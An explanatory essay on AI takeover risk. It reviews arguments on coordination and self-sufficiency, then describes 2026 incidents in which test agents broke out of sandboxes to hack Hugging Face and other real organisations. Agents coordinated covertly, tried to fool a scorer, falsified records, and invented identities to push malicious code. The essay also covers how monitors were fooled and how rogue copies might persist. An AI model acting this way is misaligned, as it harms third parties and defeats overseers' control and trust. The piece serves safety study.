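An AI that is called "no smarter than people" may match them only at its weakest skill and be far better at the rest. Suppose a job takes ten skills, and AI overtakes people at them one at a time. It can't do the whole job as well as a person until it catches up at the tenth, and by then it may have been far ahead at the other nine for years. For example, the first AI to match a good human hacker at planning a long attack will already have read more than any hacker and will write code many times faster.

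AI may not need the tenth skill. The first chess programs to beat the world's best players probably had worse intuition about positions than their opponents, but won because they could search through many more moves. Programs that could beat the best Go players still had a blind spot that amateurs could learn to exploit. AI's weakness at a skill people find essential is reassuring only if AI can't get the same result without it.

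In some tasks, however, strength in one skill can't make up for weakness in another. If a plot has ten steps that must all succeed, a person with a 90% chance at each step has about a 35% chance overall. An AI with a 99.9% chance at nine steps and a 10% chance at the tenth has only about a 10% chance overall, despite being much better at nine of the ten steps. A takeover might be like this if, for example, it required predicting how frightened governments would react and AI was bad at that. The risk therefore depends heavily on which skills a takeover needs, and nobody has a reliable list of them.

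### Would the copies work together?

Karnofsky assumes that the copies coordinate. Copies of one model start out with the same dispositions, but that doesn't give them a common goal. If each copy's goal is to finish its own task, the copies compete for the same chips. Copies of models from different companies may have even less in common.

If human armies are any guide, AI systems would find it hard to coordinate a plot. Soldiers could overthrow most governments if they all agreed to, but coups are fairly rare and many fail, partly because plotters can't safely find out who is on their side. AI systems would have to solve the same problem while people monitored them. Suppose each copy in a plot has one chance in 10,000 of giving it away. If those chances are independent, a thousand copies will keep the secret about 90% of the time, and 100,000 copies almost never will.

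But copies of one model are less independent than soldiers, so if one would keep quiet, the others probably would too. Copies that reason alike could also recognise the same opportunity and act on it at the same time without exchanging messages. The numbers argument is therefore strongest when one model does most of the work in the economy, and weaker when many different models check each other.

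People could also lose control without any plot to take it from them. In what Sotala calls the gradual takeover, companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI because it does the job well. Eventually they depend on it too heavily to take those decisions back, even though they know the risk.

### Would defenders with AI be safe?

A rogue AI no smarter than people would face defenders with AI of their own. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on competition between countries, questions whether advanced AI gives a decisive advantage over rivals whose AI is only slightly behind. The same doubt applies to a rogue AI, whose opponents might have equally good models and far more chips to run them on.

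Karnofsky replies that a balance of power doesn't help if the defenders' AI is on the attackers' side. The outcome then depends on how the numbers and resources of all the AI systems compare with those of people. So the objection works if misaligned systems are the exception, but not if companies train their models in similar ways and the models all end up with the same flaw.

Even defenders with trustworthy AI can't stop everything. To take over, a rogue system has to beat everyone who resists it, but to kill millions of people it may need to find only one gap in their defenses. AI might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test, manufacture and administer it. Equally capable defenders therefore protect better against a decisive advantage than against a major one. A commenter on Sotala's post concluded from this that work on pandemics and nuclear weapons also reduces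 the risk from AI, because AI might use either to cause harm.

### How much power does intelligence bring?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, doubts that being smarter than people is enough to overpower them. She compares a Stone Age genius with an average American today. The genius may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while the American can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's power comes from knowledge that other people have accumulated, and from the markets and institutions that let strangers work together. An AI with only human-level intelligence and no such society behind it would gain very little from its intelligence.

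Grace thinks people often confuse what a person can do with what a society can do. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century, working on it. Similarly, an AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann would not invent a superior weapon by itself.

AI can probably learn most of what people have written down, and Grace guesses that it will absorb information and coordinate better than people. But much of a person's power depends on a job, money, legal rights and other people's trust. AI systems may have none of these. Their owners would collect the income from their work, and people would have good reason not to give important jobs to systems whose aims they couldn't verify.

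Her evidence from human life is more mixed. People with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, does not have major influence in the world. But a clever person can't make a million copies of himself or work day and night for a year, so we can learn little from these comparisons about AI that can do both.

Grace also points out that AI will be competing with people who have AI tools. An AI agent that made pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. She expects agents to keep an advantage mainly where events move quickly, and a smaller one on large, important projects, where people have time to use their tools. This is somewhat reassuring about a slow accumulation of power, but less so about a cyberattack that is over in minutes.

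These are good reasons to think that one human-level AI, or a few, could not take over the world, but they are much weaker against Karnofsky's scenario, as Grace largely accepts. She writes that the outcome probably depends on how much thinking AI systems can do in total, and how much of it they direct at taking power. If 1% of Karnofsky's 300 million copies worked secretly on a takeover, that would be 3 million, more than the US armed forces. If there were 300,000 copies in total, 1% would be 3,000, and people would have a much better chance of stopping them.

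The social barriers may not last either. Companies that want AI to do more have a strong incentive to give it bank accounts, passwords and authority over staff, and each of these makes it less like Alice and more like Bob.

Grace's last objection is that the argument would also apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from most people's, they can do far more than any individual, and they seek power, yet people mostly keep them under control. One answer is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or quit. A company staffed by copies of a misaligned AI would lack that safeguard. Grace concluded that AI wiping out humanity was a reasonable concern, but did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

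### Would a failed attempt serve as a warning?

If early AI takeover attempts are likely to fail, people might learn from one and act before AI becomes strong enough to succeed. But *How dangerous is human-level AI?* raises the possibility that no AI will make a visible attempt while it is still weak. In the post's example, an AI that wants to make paperclips expects its engineers to shut it down at the end of the year. It may still spend the year making 100,000 paperclips in its one factory rather than attempt a takeover that would probably fail.

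Whether an AI would be this cautious depends on its goals. If a successful takeover would bring it a trillion paperclips, even a one-in-a-million chance is worth a million paperclips on average, ten times the 100,000 it would get from the safe plan. An AI with more modest goals would have no reason to gamble. Grace observes that trying to take over the universe would be an absurd way to pursue almost any human goal, and the same may be true of many AI goals.

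A visible takeover attempt might not lead to an adequate response, either. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but compares a takeover to a civil war, in which peace can turn to fighting very quickly once people see a chance of winning. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) is more pessimistic. It argues that a competent civilisation would catch AI slightly above human level, but that ours might fail to stop it even if its goals were obviously bad and its methods obviously dangerous. Companies kept deploying coding agents after OpenAI disclosed that two of its own had weakened the company's safeguards, although that was a far smaller event than an attempted takeover.

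A failed takeover attempt would be most useful if it was frightening enough to change policy but did little damage. Nobody can count on that, because an AI with a major strategic advantage could fail and still kill ten million people.

### When people direct the harm

People could also use AI for mass killing without the system taking any initiative. This requires less of the AI, because a terrorist or government can supply the motive, the plan and the laboratory, and use AI only for the skills they lack. AI may therefore make such an attack possible well before it could carry one out by itself.

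The defences are also different. Making AI do what its users intend does not protect anyone when a user intends a massacre, so developers have to train models to refuse such requests and limit who can use the most dangerous abilities. Police and intelligence agencies can also look for the people involved. Such an attack could kill millions while AI was still far too weak to overpower humanity.

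## Which dangerous behaviours have AI agents already shown?

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations while taking tests, though nobody had asked them to attack anything outside the test. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed cases that summer. These cases came nowhere near a takeover, but they show what agents did when they had hard tasks, weak barriers and little supervision, whereas arguments about takeover mostly rest on guesses about what AI systems would do given the chance.

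All of the tests measured hacking skill. In a typical test, the agent has to break into a target the testers set up and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The testers had switched off the filters that normally stop a released model from hacking, to find out the most the agent could do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task names a flaw in a piece of software, and the agent must get the flag using only that flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which worked for days. It meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other.

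Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. An agent stuck on an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared service that supplied software packages. More than 50 agents were using this message board within a few hours. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there.

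The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without hacking the target. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a second checker would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this second checker, which OpenAI had not set up.

Their search for clues about the scoring led them to Hugging Face. They got onto the internet through a flaw in the package service. They then used login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed, along with flaws in the company's own systems, to run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copy four private collections of code. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code on one server to administrator-level control in several parts of the network in under 13 hours.

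About 700 agents took part in the attack. On July 12, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, and METR could not find out why. As a result, the attack had already faded when Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13.

### How the agents worked together

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. The attack is therefore some of the first real evidence on whether copies of a model would work together without human direction, which is an assumption in Karnofsky's takeover scenario.

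One agent with a large budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that traced back to it. The agents developed rules for sharing equipment that let an agent put a hold on a resource or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

Some agents also gave up their own chance of success to help the group learn what the scorer did after an agent submitted its answer. The group could learn this only from an agent whose run was ending, so recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, or that had already seen the flag and therefore expected the imagined checker to fail them. In a related experiment, one agent told a volunteer to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath".

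The agents' coordination was far from perfect. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Others overwrote each other's work. METR's staff couldn't tell how much of the organising helped the agents and how much distracted them. In the period METR studied, the agents never found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

None of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted a person, and METR found only three to six that considered it. Human plots often fail because somebody talks, so this is worrying for anyone who hopes that copies will inform on each other. But the agents had no obvious way to contact a person, and some treated the message board as the proper authority to report to. They also had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, because they all believed they faced the same scorer. Agents with different jobs might help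 each other less.

### Did the agents know it was wrong?

Many of the agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server", meaning that Hugging Face was off limits. Another refused to take part in what it called malicious activity. A third used stolen access but avoided deleting or restarting anything.

Two agents were using a hacked computer when one asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request a private dataset. The other vetoed the idea because the email might manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. But ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One explained its decision to carry on with "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

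The agents mostly aimed their deception at the automated scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found that an agent had falsified the record of its actions, always as a small, obvious test of the technique. The agents also tried to get around automated security checks. They deceived people much less often. The clearest examples were the harmless-sounding descriptions they attached to malicious code they submitted to Hugging Face.

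Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. This fits METR's account of the motives. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. About a fifth also wrote about helping their peers.

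These counts are rough. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR found that these agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and in one case failed to point out that a misleading description was deceptive. METR therefore can't rule out worse deception than it found. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered. The questions OpenAI and METR agreed on did not include whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

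### The warnings OpenAI missed

In May, agents in training had begun leaving each other messages in the package service. On June 26, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced it to the test, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 4, the agents' heavy traffic took the service down. OpenAI fixed the flaw it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents had a new message board by the following night.

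Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI did not realise until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. By then, agents had also gained administrator-level control of part of OpenAI's research network. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. Rewards like this teach a model to look for a way around any barrier. OpenAI found that such probing increased during one of the research model's training runs.

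OpenAI also reports that its models' tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in its commercial products. Its automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These results are reassuring about the products, but less so about research inside the company, where the most capable models run first, often without those protections.

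### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own tests for similar behaviour. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases on July 30, and a fuller assessment in September added a fourth. In all four, the instructions told a version of Claude that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Each agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

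The cases differ in how much the models understood:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in the public library that most Python programmers use. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that all this was a simulation.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. The company shared a name with the fictional target in the exercise, so the model assumed that it was allowed to attack. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
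- An internal research model decided that it was working inside a replica of the entire internet, and broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties. It stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems in January, after it had tried to abandon its task and found that it couldn't.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two of the first three affected organisations had not noticed the breach until Anthropic told them, and that Anthropic had not been able to reach the third.

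In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September. By then it had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with the evidence changed. As the evidence that the systems were real grew stronger, the model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence left no doubt. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence one piece at a time, without the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

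Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue. It calls the other fault recklessness. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. But some of its tests raise doubts about how sincere Mythos 5 was. The model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer, and an analysis of its internal workings gave weak evidence that it was less sure that it was in a simulation than it claimed.

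This matters for monitoring, which relies heavily on models writing down their bad intentions. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. It would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning that nothing was real led the monitor to the same conclusion. Anthropic's newer monitors that block actions as they happen did catch the behaviour.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation. Its checks before releasing Mythos 5 had not detected misalignment this severe.

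### The fake reviewers

The clearest case of AI agents deceiving people comes from the British government's tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI deliberately left the internet connection on so that agents could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, most of them through one agent pursuing one plan.

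That agent wanted to get malicious code into a real open-source software project maintained by volunteers. It researched the maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages trying to get people or their AI coding assistants to run harmful programs.

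The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. On July 28, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test system, and they ended every run within an hour. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AISI gives several reasons for caution. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, and none told it to leave real people alone. It may sometimes have thought the people were part of the exercise. But faulty prompts can't fully explain this behaviour, since agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

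### Were any of these bids for power?

In all of the cases, agents pursued a task recklessly. They also deceived a machine in the Hugging Face case and people in the AISI case. None of the investigators reports an attempt to gain lasting power. In its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months before the July attacks, METR likewise knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

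The agents did acquire power in a smaller sense by collecting passwords, creating administrator accounts and taking over machines, often before they knew how they would use them. Two-thirds of the 100 agents that METR classified showed a general interest in getting more shared access. People who worry about takeover have long predicted this behaviour, because access and resources help with almost any goal. Here the goal was a test score, and an agent had no further use for the access once its run was over. An agent with a months-long goal would have more reason to keep the access it gained.

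An agent could cause a catastrophe without wanting power. One that will attack a stranger's systems for the sake of a test might also attack a hospital or a power company if its task seemed to require it. Better alignment training may fix this recklessness, and developers can measure their progress because the behaviour is easy to provoke in tests. The same tests might not detect a scheming agent, which could behave perfectly while it waits for a good opportunity.

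### How long could a rogue deployment last?

In its spring assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR examined how well a group of unauthorised agents could withstand attempts to stop it. METR had access to each company's most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the company used and monitored its agents.

The agents of February and March could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, which are the skills a hidden group of agents would need most. METR concluded that the agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a priority.

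The companies' monitoring also had weaknesses. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher planned the attacks in private notes, whereas a model has to do most of its hard thinking in written reasoning that monitors can read. Monitors with access to the notes would have caught the plan almost immediately, so METR judged that fooling the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time. That conclusion depends on models continuing to need written reasoning and on that reasoning staying honest enough to reveal their plans, and either could change.

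Companies took part in the assessment voluntarily and could withdraw without anyone finding out. They could also remove private information from the published report. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to preserve its working relationships. It tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

The July attack is a partial test of METR's forecast that rogue deployments would soon become much harder to stop. The agents kept an unauthorised project going for days inside a leading company, but they were hardly stealthy, since their predecessors had crashed a service the company depended on. They lasted because nobody understood what the alerts meant. Once OpenAI understood, it reported shutting down every job using that family of models within three days, although it found one more version running on July 29. So the spring verdict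 seems to have held for a company that is trying hard to stop its agents. In July, the agents lasted more than a week while the company wasn't trying to stop them.

### Copying is easier than surviving

An AI system that could run outside its developer's computers would be beyond the developer's control. In METR's threat model for such "rogue replication", the system has to obtain a copy of a model and computers to run it on, multiply, and avoid shutdown.

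An agent could obtain a model by stealing the files that make up its own model from the developer. It could also download a model whose developer has published the files, though that model would usually be weaker. The agents in the July attack were looking for information about a scorer, not for copies of themselves.

Finding computers to run on would be harder for an AI than the July attack suggests. In that attack, the agents ran small programs on Hugging Face's servers while the models themselves kept running at OpenAI. Running a large model takes far more hardware. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fills a terabyte of memory if each parameter takes up one byte. A top-end AI chip holds a few hundred gigabytes at most, so each copy of the model needs several chips working together. Whoever pays for those chips is likely to notice when they're busy.

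Growth and shutdown have to be considered together. Let T be the average time a running copy takes to set up another one, and L the average time before somebody shuts a copy down. Each copy then leaves behind about

R = L / T

new copies, much as an infected person passes on a disease. Suppose a copy needs four weeks to get the money and machines for a new one. If defenders find each copy after three weeks on average, R is 0.75, and a population of 100 shrinks to about six after ten generations. If they take six weeks, R is 1.5, and the same 100 copies become nearly 6,000. The copies are equally good at copying themselves in both cases. What differs is how fast people find them.

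Tests of self-replication mostly measure whether an agent can copy itself, rather than whether the copies would last. AISI's RepliBench, from 2025, split replication into separate skills and tested models on each. Models at the time could rent cloud computers and copy a model's files out of a weakly protected system, but they struggled to pass computing providers' identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results are out of date. The distinction between copying and lasting is still useful, because a test in which no one tries to stop the agent can show that it can copy itself but not that the copies would last.

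The summer's incidents also showed that agents' access and methods can outlast them, even without any copying of models. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control. In the AISI case, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. A company that shuts down a group of agents therefore also has to find everything they left behind, or later agents may continue from where they stopped.

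### The levels reached so far

AI agents have reached the first of the five levels, unauthorised harmful acts, many times, and with several companies' models.

Whether they have reached the second, a small rogue deployment, depends on how strictly one reads the definition. OpenAI had started every one of the July agents itself, so none of them was an extra copy running in secret. But nobody in charge knew that some 1,200 of them had formed a group, and nobody had authorised the group to do anything. If a rogue deployment is any set of agents whose activity people don't know about, the group was one, and not an especially small one. If the agents must also start themselves or keep themselves running, the group fell just short.

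The third level, autonomous replication, requires an AI system to keep copies of itself running without human help. The July agents had broken into dozens of outside servers, but OpenAI could still stop them by ending their runs, because their model was not running anywhere else. No incident described here comes close to the fourth level, takeover, or the fifth, survival without people.

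## What would AI need to keep going without people, and how soon?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's servers, and those servers run only because people operate power stations, replace broken hardware and make new chips. An AI system that copied itself to other computers would escape its developer but still depend on those people. Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) defines AI systems as self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human died. A data centre that ran on solar panels for a year and then broke down would not meet this definition.

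Passing the test depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. A model might be skilled enough to run the power grid through robots, but if power companies still employ people and own few robots, the grid could fail before the model got any robots built. Cotra is happy with this definition because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their operations as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. Someone who expects slower adoption should predict a later date, even if they agree with her about how capable AI will become.

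### Power, chips and new supplies

AI systems would first have to keep the power on. Cables, transformers, cooling pumps and buildings wear out, so robots would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace them.

Next, the systems would have to make more copies of themselves. In the same post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests that they could begin by making their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. That would work only for a while. Suppose 10% of the chips fail each year without being replaced, while better software doubles the number of copies per chip every year for three years and then stops improving. The number of copies would grow almost sixfold in those three years, then shrink by 10% a year and return to its original level about 17 years after that.

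To keep growing, the systems would need new chips. They would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, and use lithography machines to print circuit patterns on the wafers with light. They would also need buildings to hold the chips and power stations to run them. Mining equipment and lithography machines wear out, so the systems would have to be able to make replacements, along with the machines that make their parts.

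A proposal for self-expanding industry on the Moon, which Jack Clark summarises, gives some idea of what AI would need to make to keep going without people. It has six generations of manufacturing. The first makes things like water, crude alloys and solar cells, and plastics and rubber come later. Only the sixth can make all of its own electronics. AI systems on Earth would start with working factories, but chips would still be among the hardest things for them to keep making.

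Robots would have to do the physical work at every stage. They wouldn't need to look like people, and a robot bolted to a factory floor is often better at its one job than a humanoid robot would be. But some robots would also have to climb pylons and crawl under floors.

Finally, the systems would have to solve problems nobody had prepared them for. Mines run out, and the systems' own industry might heat or pollute its surroundings. The Sun could cause a geomagnetic storm that damages power grids across a continent. Cotra thinks long-term growth would require science and technology far beyond what people have now.

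No major industry has come close to running without people. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra notes that tractors and combine harvesters have made farming vastly more productive, yet farms would produce nothing if nobody could work on them. She uses "adequacy" for the first point at which machines can produce anything in a sector by themselves, however badly. A barely self-sufficient AI population would have reached adequacy in everything needed to produce and run AI. Cotra expects AI to automate AI research first, and the resulting systems to learn physical skills from much less data than today's models need. The main work left would then be to deploy AI in enough places and build enough machines for it to operate.

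### Ten years or fifty?

In January, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagreed. In a magazine interview with both of them, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

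Lee argues mostly from experience. Six years before the interview, he visited a university campus where Starship's wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well and needed no great breakthrough, so he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profit margins held them back. Waymo now has working driverless taxis, but it will still need years to build and license enough of them to replace most human-driven taxis.

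These are fair warnings about how long physical products take, but human engineers did most of the work in both cases. Cotra's forecast assumes that AI becomes much more intelligent while companies are automating physical work, so the engineering would go faster. Starship's thin margins are also a poor guide to the AI industry, which has a lot of money and can't get enough chips.

### Are robots held back by their minds or their bodies?

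Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots, but most of the robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because the AI that controls them isn't good enough. If she is right, a better model could make existing robots useful almost immediately. Lee agrees that the AI may be ready within ten years but thinks the hardware won't be.

The best evidence for Cotra's view comes from GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. By the fifth attempt, the painting was very good. Before Astra, companies had usually needed a separate model trained on robot data to control a robot arm.

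XDOF, a robotics company, tests AI models on 16 tasks for two-armed robots, running each task 30 times. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Since a better model more than doubled the success rate, the robot's body can't have been the main limit on these tasks.

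The first Astra was far too slow for most factory work, though. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that it took about 18.6 seconds to decide on each action. Putting a pen in a holder took four hours and cost $55, whereas a BMW production line allows 37 seconds to load a part. Astra got a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece in only two of 20. Models get faster and cheaper quickly, so the delay may not last. The failures with the puzzle piece are more worrying, because Lee thinks the robots' bodies fall short at precise finger work.

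Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the Roomba maker iRobot, argues in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that nobody has built jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Most robot hands are still two parallel jaws that open and close, much like those of the 1960s. He also thinks companies are training robots on the wrong data, because they film people doing chores and video doesn't record how hard a person is gripping. The human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, according to a 2025 Fortune article on Brooks. Brooks has a stake in the argument, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors.

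Robots may not need humanlike hands to do human work. The interviewer, Clara Collier, mentioned the common reply to Brooks that robots can combine a pressure sensor with infrared and other sensors, as driverless cars add radar to cameras. Lee himself suggested that people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, already has humanoid robots plugging flexible cables into battery packs, and claims they work at human speed with 99% reliability.

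But CATL's robots do one task in one kind of factory. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed what robots could do without human control in early 2026 and found that the main bottleneck was coping with new objects, settings and tasks. Warehouse robots could pick up thousands of kinds of item with over 99% reliability, but no robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a desktop computer. In the best attempt at assembling flat-pack furniture, the robot handled only one kind of plank and a person did up the screws. Systems repairing a power grid by themselves would constantly meet objects they had never handled. General models like Astra may help most here, because they don't need new training for each task.

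### How long would the robots last?

Lee's second complaint is that robot bodies break. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut.

This matters even if AI has plenty of robots, because some of them have to make replacements for the others. Let L be how long a robot lasts and w the amount of robot labour it takes to make a new one, counting everything from the mine to the assembly line. To keep its numbers steady, the population has to spend a share

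w / L

of its labour on replacing itself. Suppose w is ten weeks. If robots last five years, replacement takes about 4% of their labour, which leaves nearly all of it for power stations and chip factories. If they last 20 weeks, it takes half. If they last one week, the population can't survive at all. A test of whether a robot can tie a knot reveals nothing about L.

People can repair robots today, so companies may accept robots that break often. Robots could therefore become common long before they can maintain themselves.

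### How many robots, and how soon?

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid prototype with human-like abilities to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate if production of good robots were doubling every year. He agreed that costs and output become predictable once production takes off, but he thinks reliability doesn't. His example is Waymo's software, which handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict when it would reach 99.99%.

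In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They warn that the trend is unreliable because it starts from almost nothing. In August 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) projected that companies would ship more than 50,000 that year. If shipments doubled every year from that level, the cumulative total would pass 100 million in 2036, or in 2032 if they doubled every six months. Neither total subtracts robots that wear out.

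Even if demand were unlimited, companies would first have to build factories, which takes six to nine months in China at best and usually two years or more in the West. They would also run short of reducers, the precision gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a strong, slow movement. The world now makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. Denain and Rivière imagine that demand explodes at the end of 2027. They conclude that by the end of 2030 the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. They assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots building robots. Much smarter AI could therefore make the expansion faster.

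Lee treats humanoid robots as an early warning that AI could keep going without people. He expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, so he would take a small number of humanoids as a sign that AI still needs people. If their numbers rose sharply, even with mediocre hands, he would take it as a sign that he was wrong. Their numbers are rising fast, with over 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026 according to the latest count, in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). But much of the growth came from shops, theme parks and public venues. In April, IDC (2026) found that more than 85% of humanoids were used for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. These uses are poor evidence that robots can replace the people who maintain power stations.

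Cotra would watch robot hands and humanoid production too, but would also count specialised machines. She wants somebody to map everything that goes into producing AI and record which jobs people still do. Nobody seems to have done this, so neither of them can say how far along the process is.

### Could AI restart a chip factory?

A lot of what factory workers know isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind all the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

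Cotra gives two reasons why AI might do better. Companies may already have trained AI on this knowledge, since automating the work would be profitable. Or AI may be able to work it out again from textbooks and experiments, doing the job badly at first and then improving.

Lee doubts that automating chip factories would be so profitable. A factory without workers would save their salaries but might not make chips any faster, and he assumes that most of the routine work is already automated. Cotra and Collier reply that the larger profit would come from building more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, can't supply as many as AI companies want, and new factories elsewhere struggle to find trained staff. Lee accepts that more factories would be profitable but suggests that the unwritten knowledge may be what is hard to move. If so, this partly supports Cotra's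 argument, because the scarcer the knowledge is, the more companies will pay to get it into an AI system.

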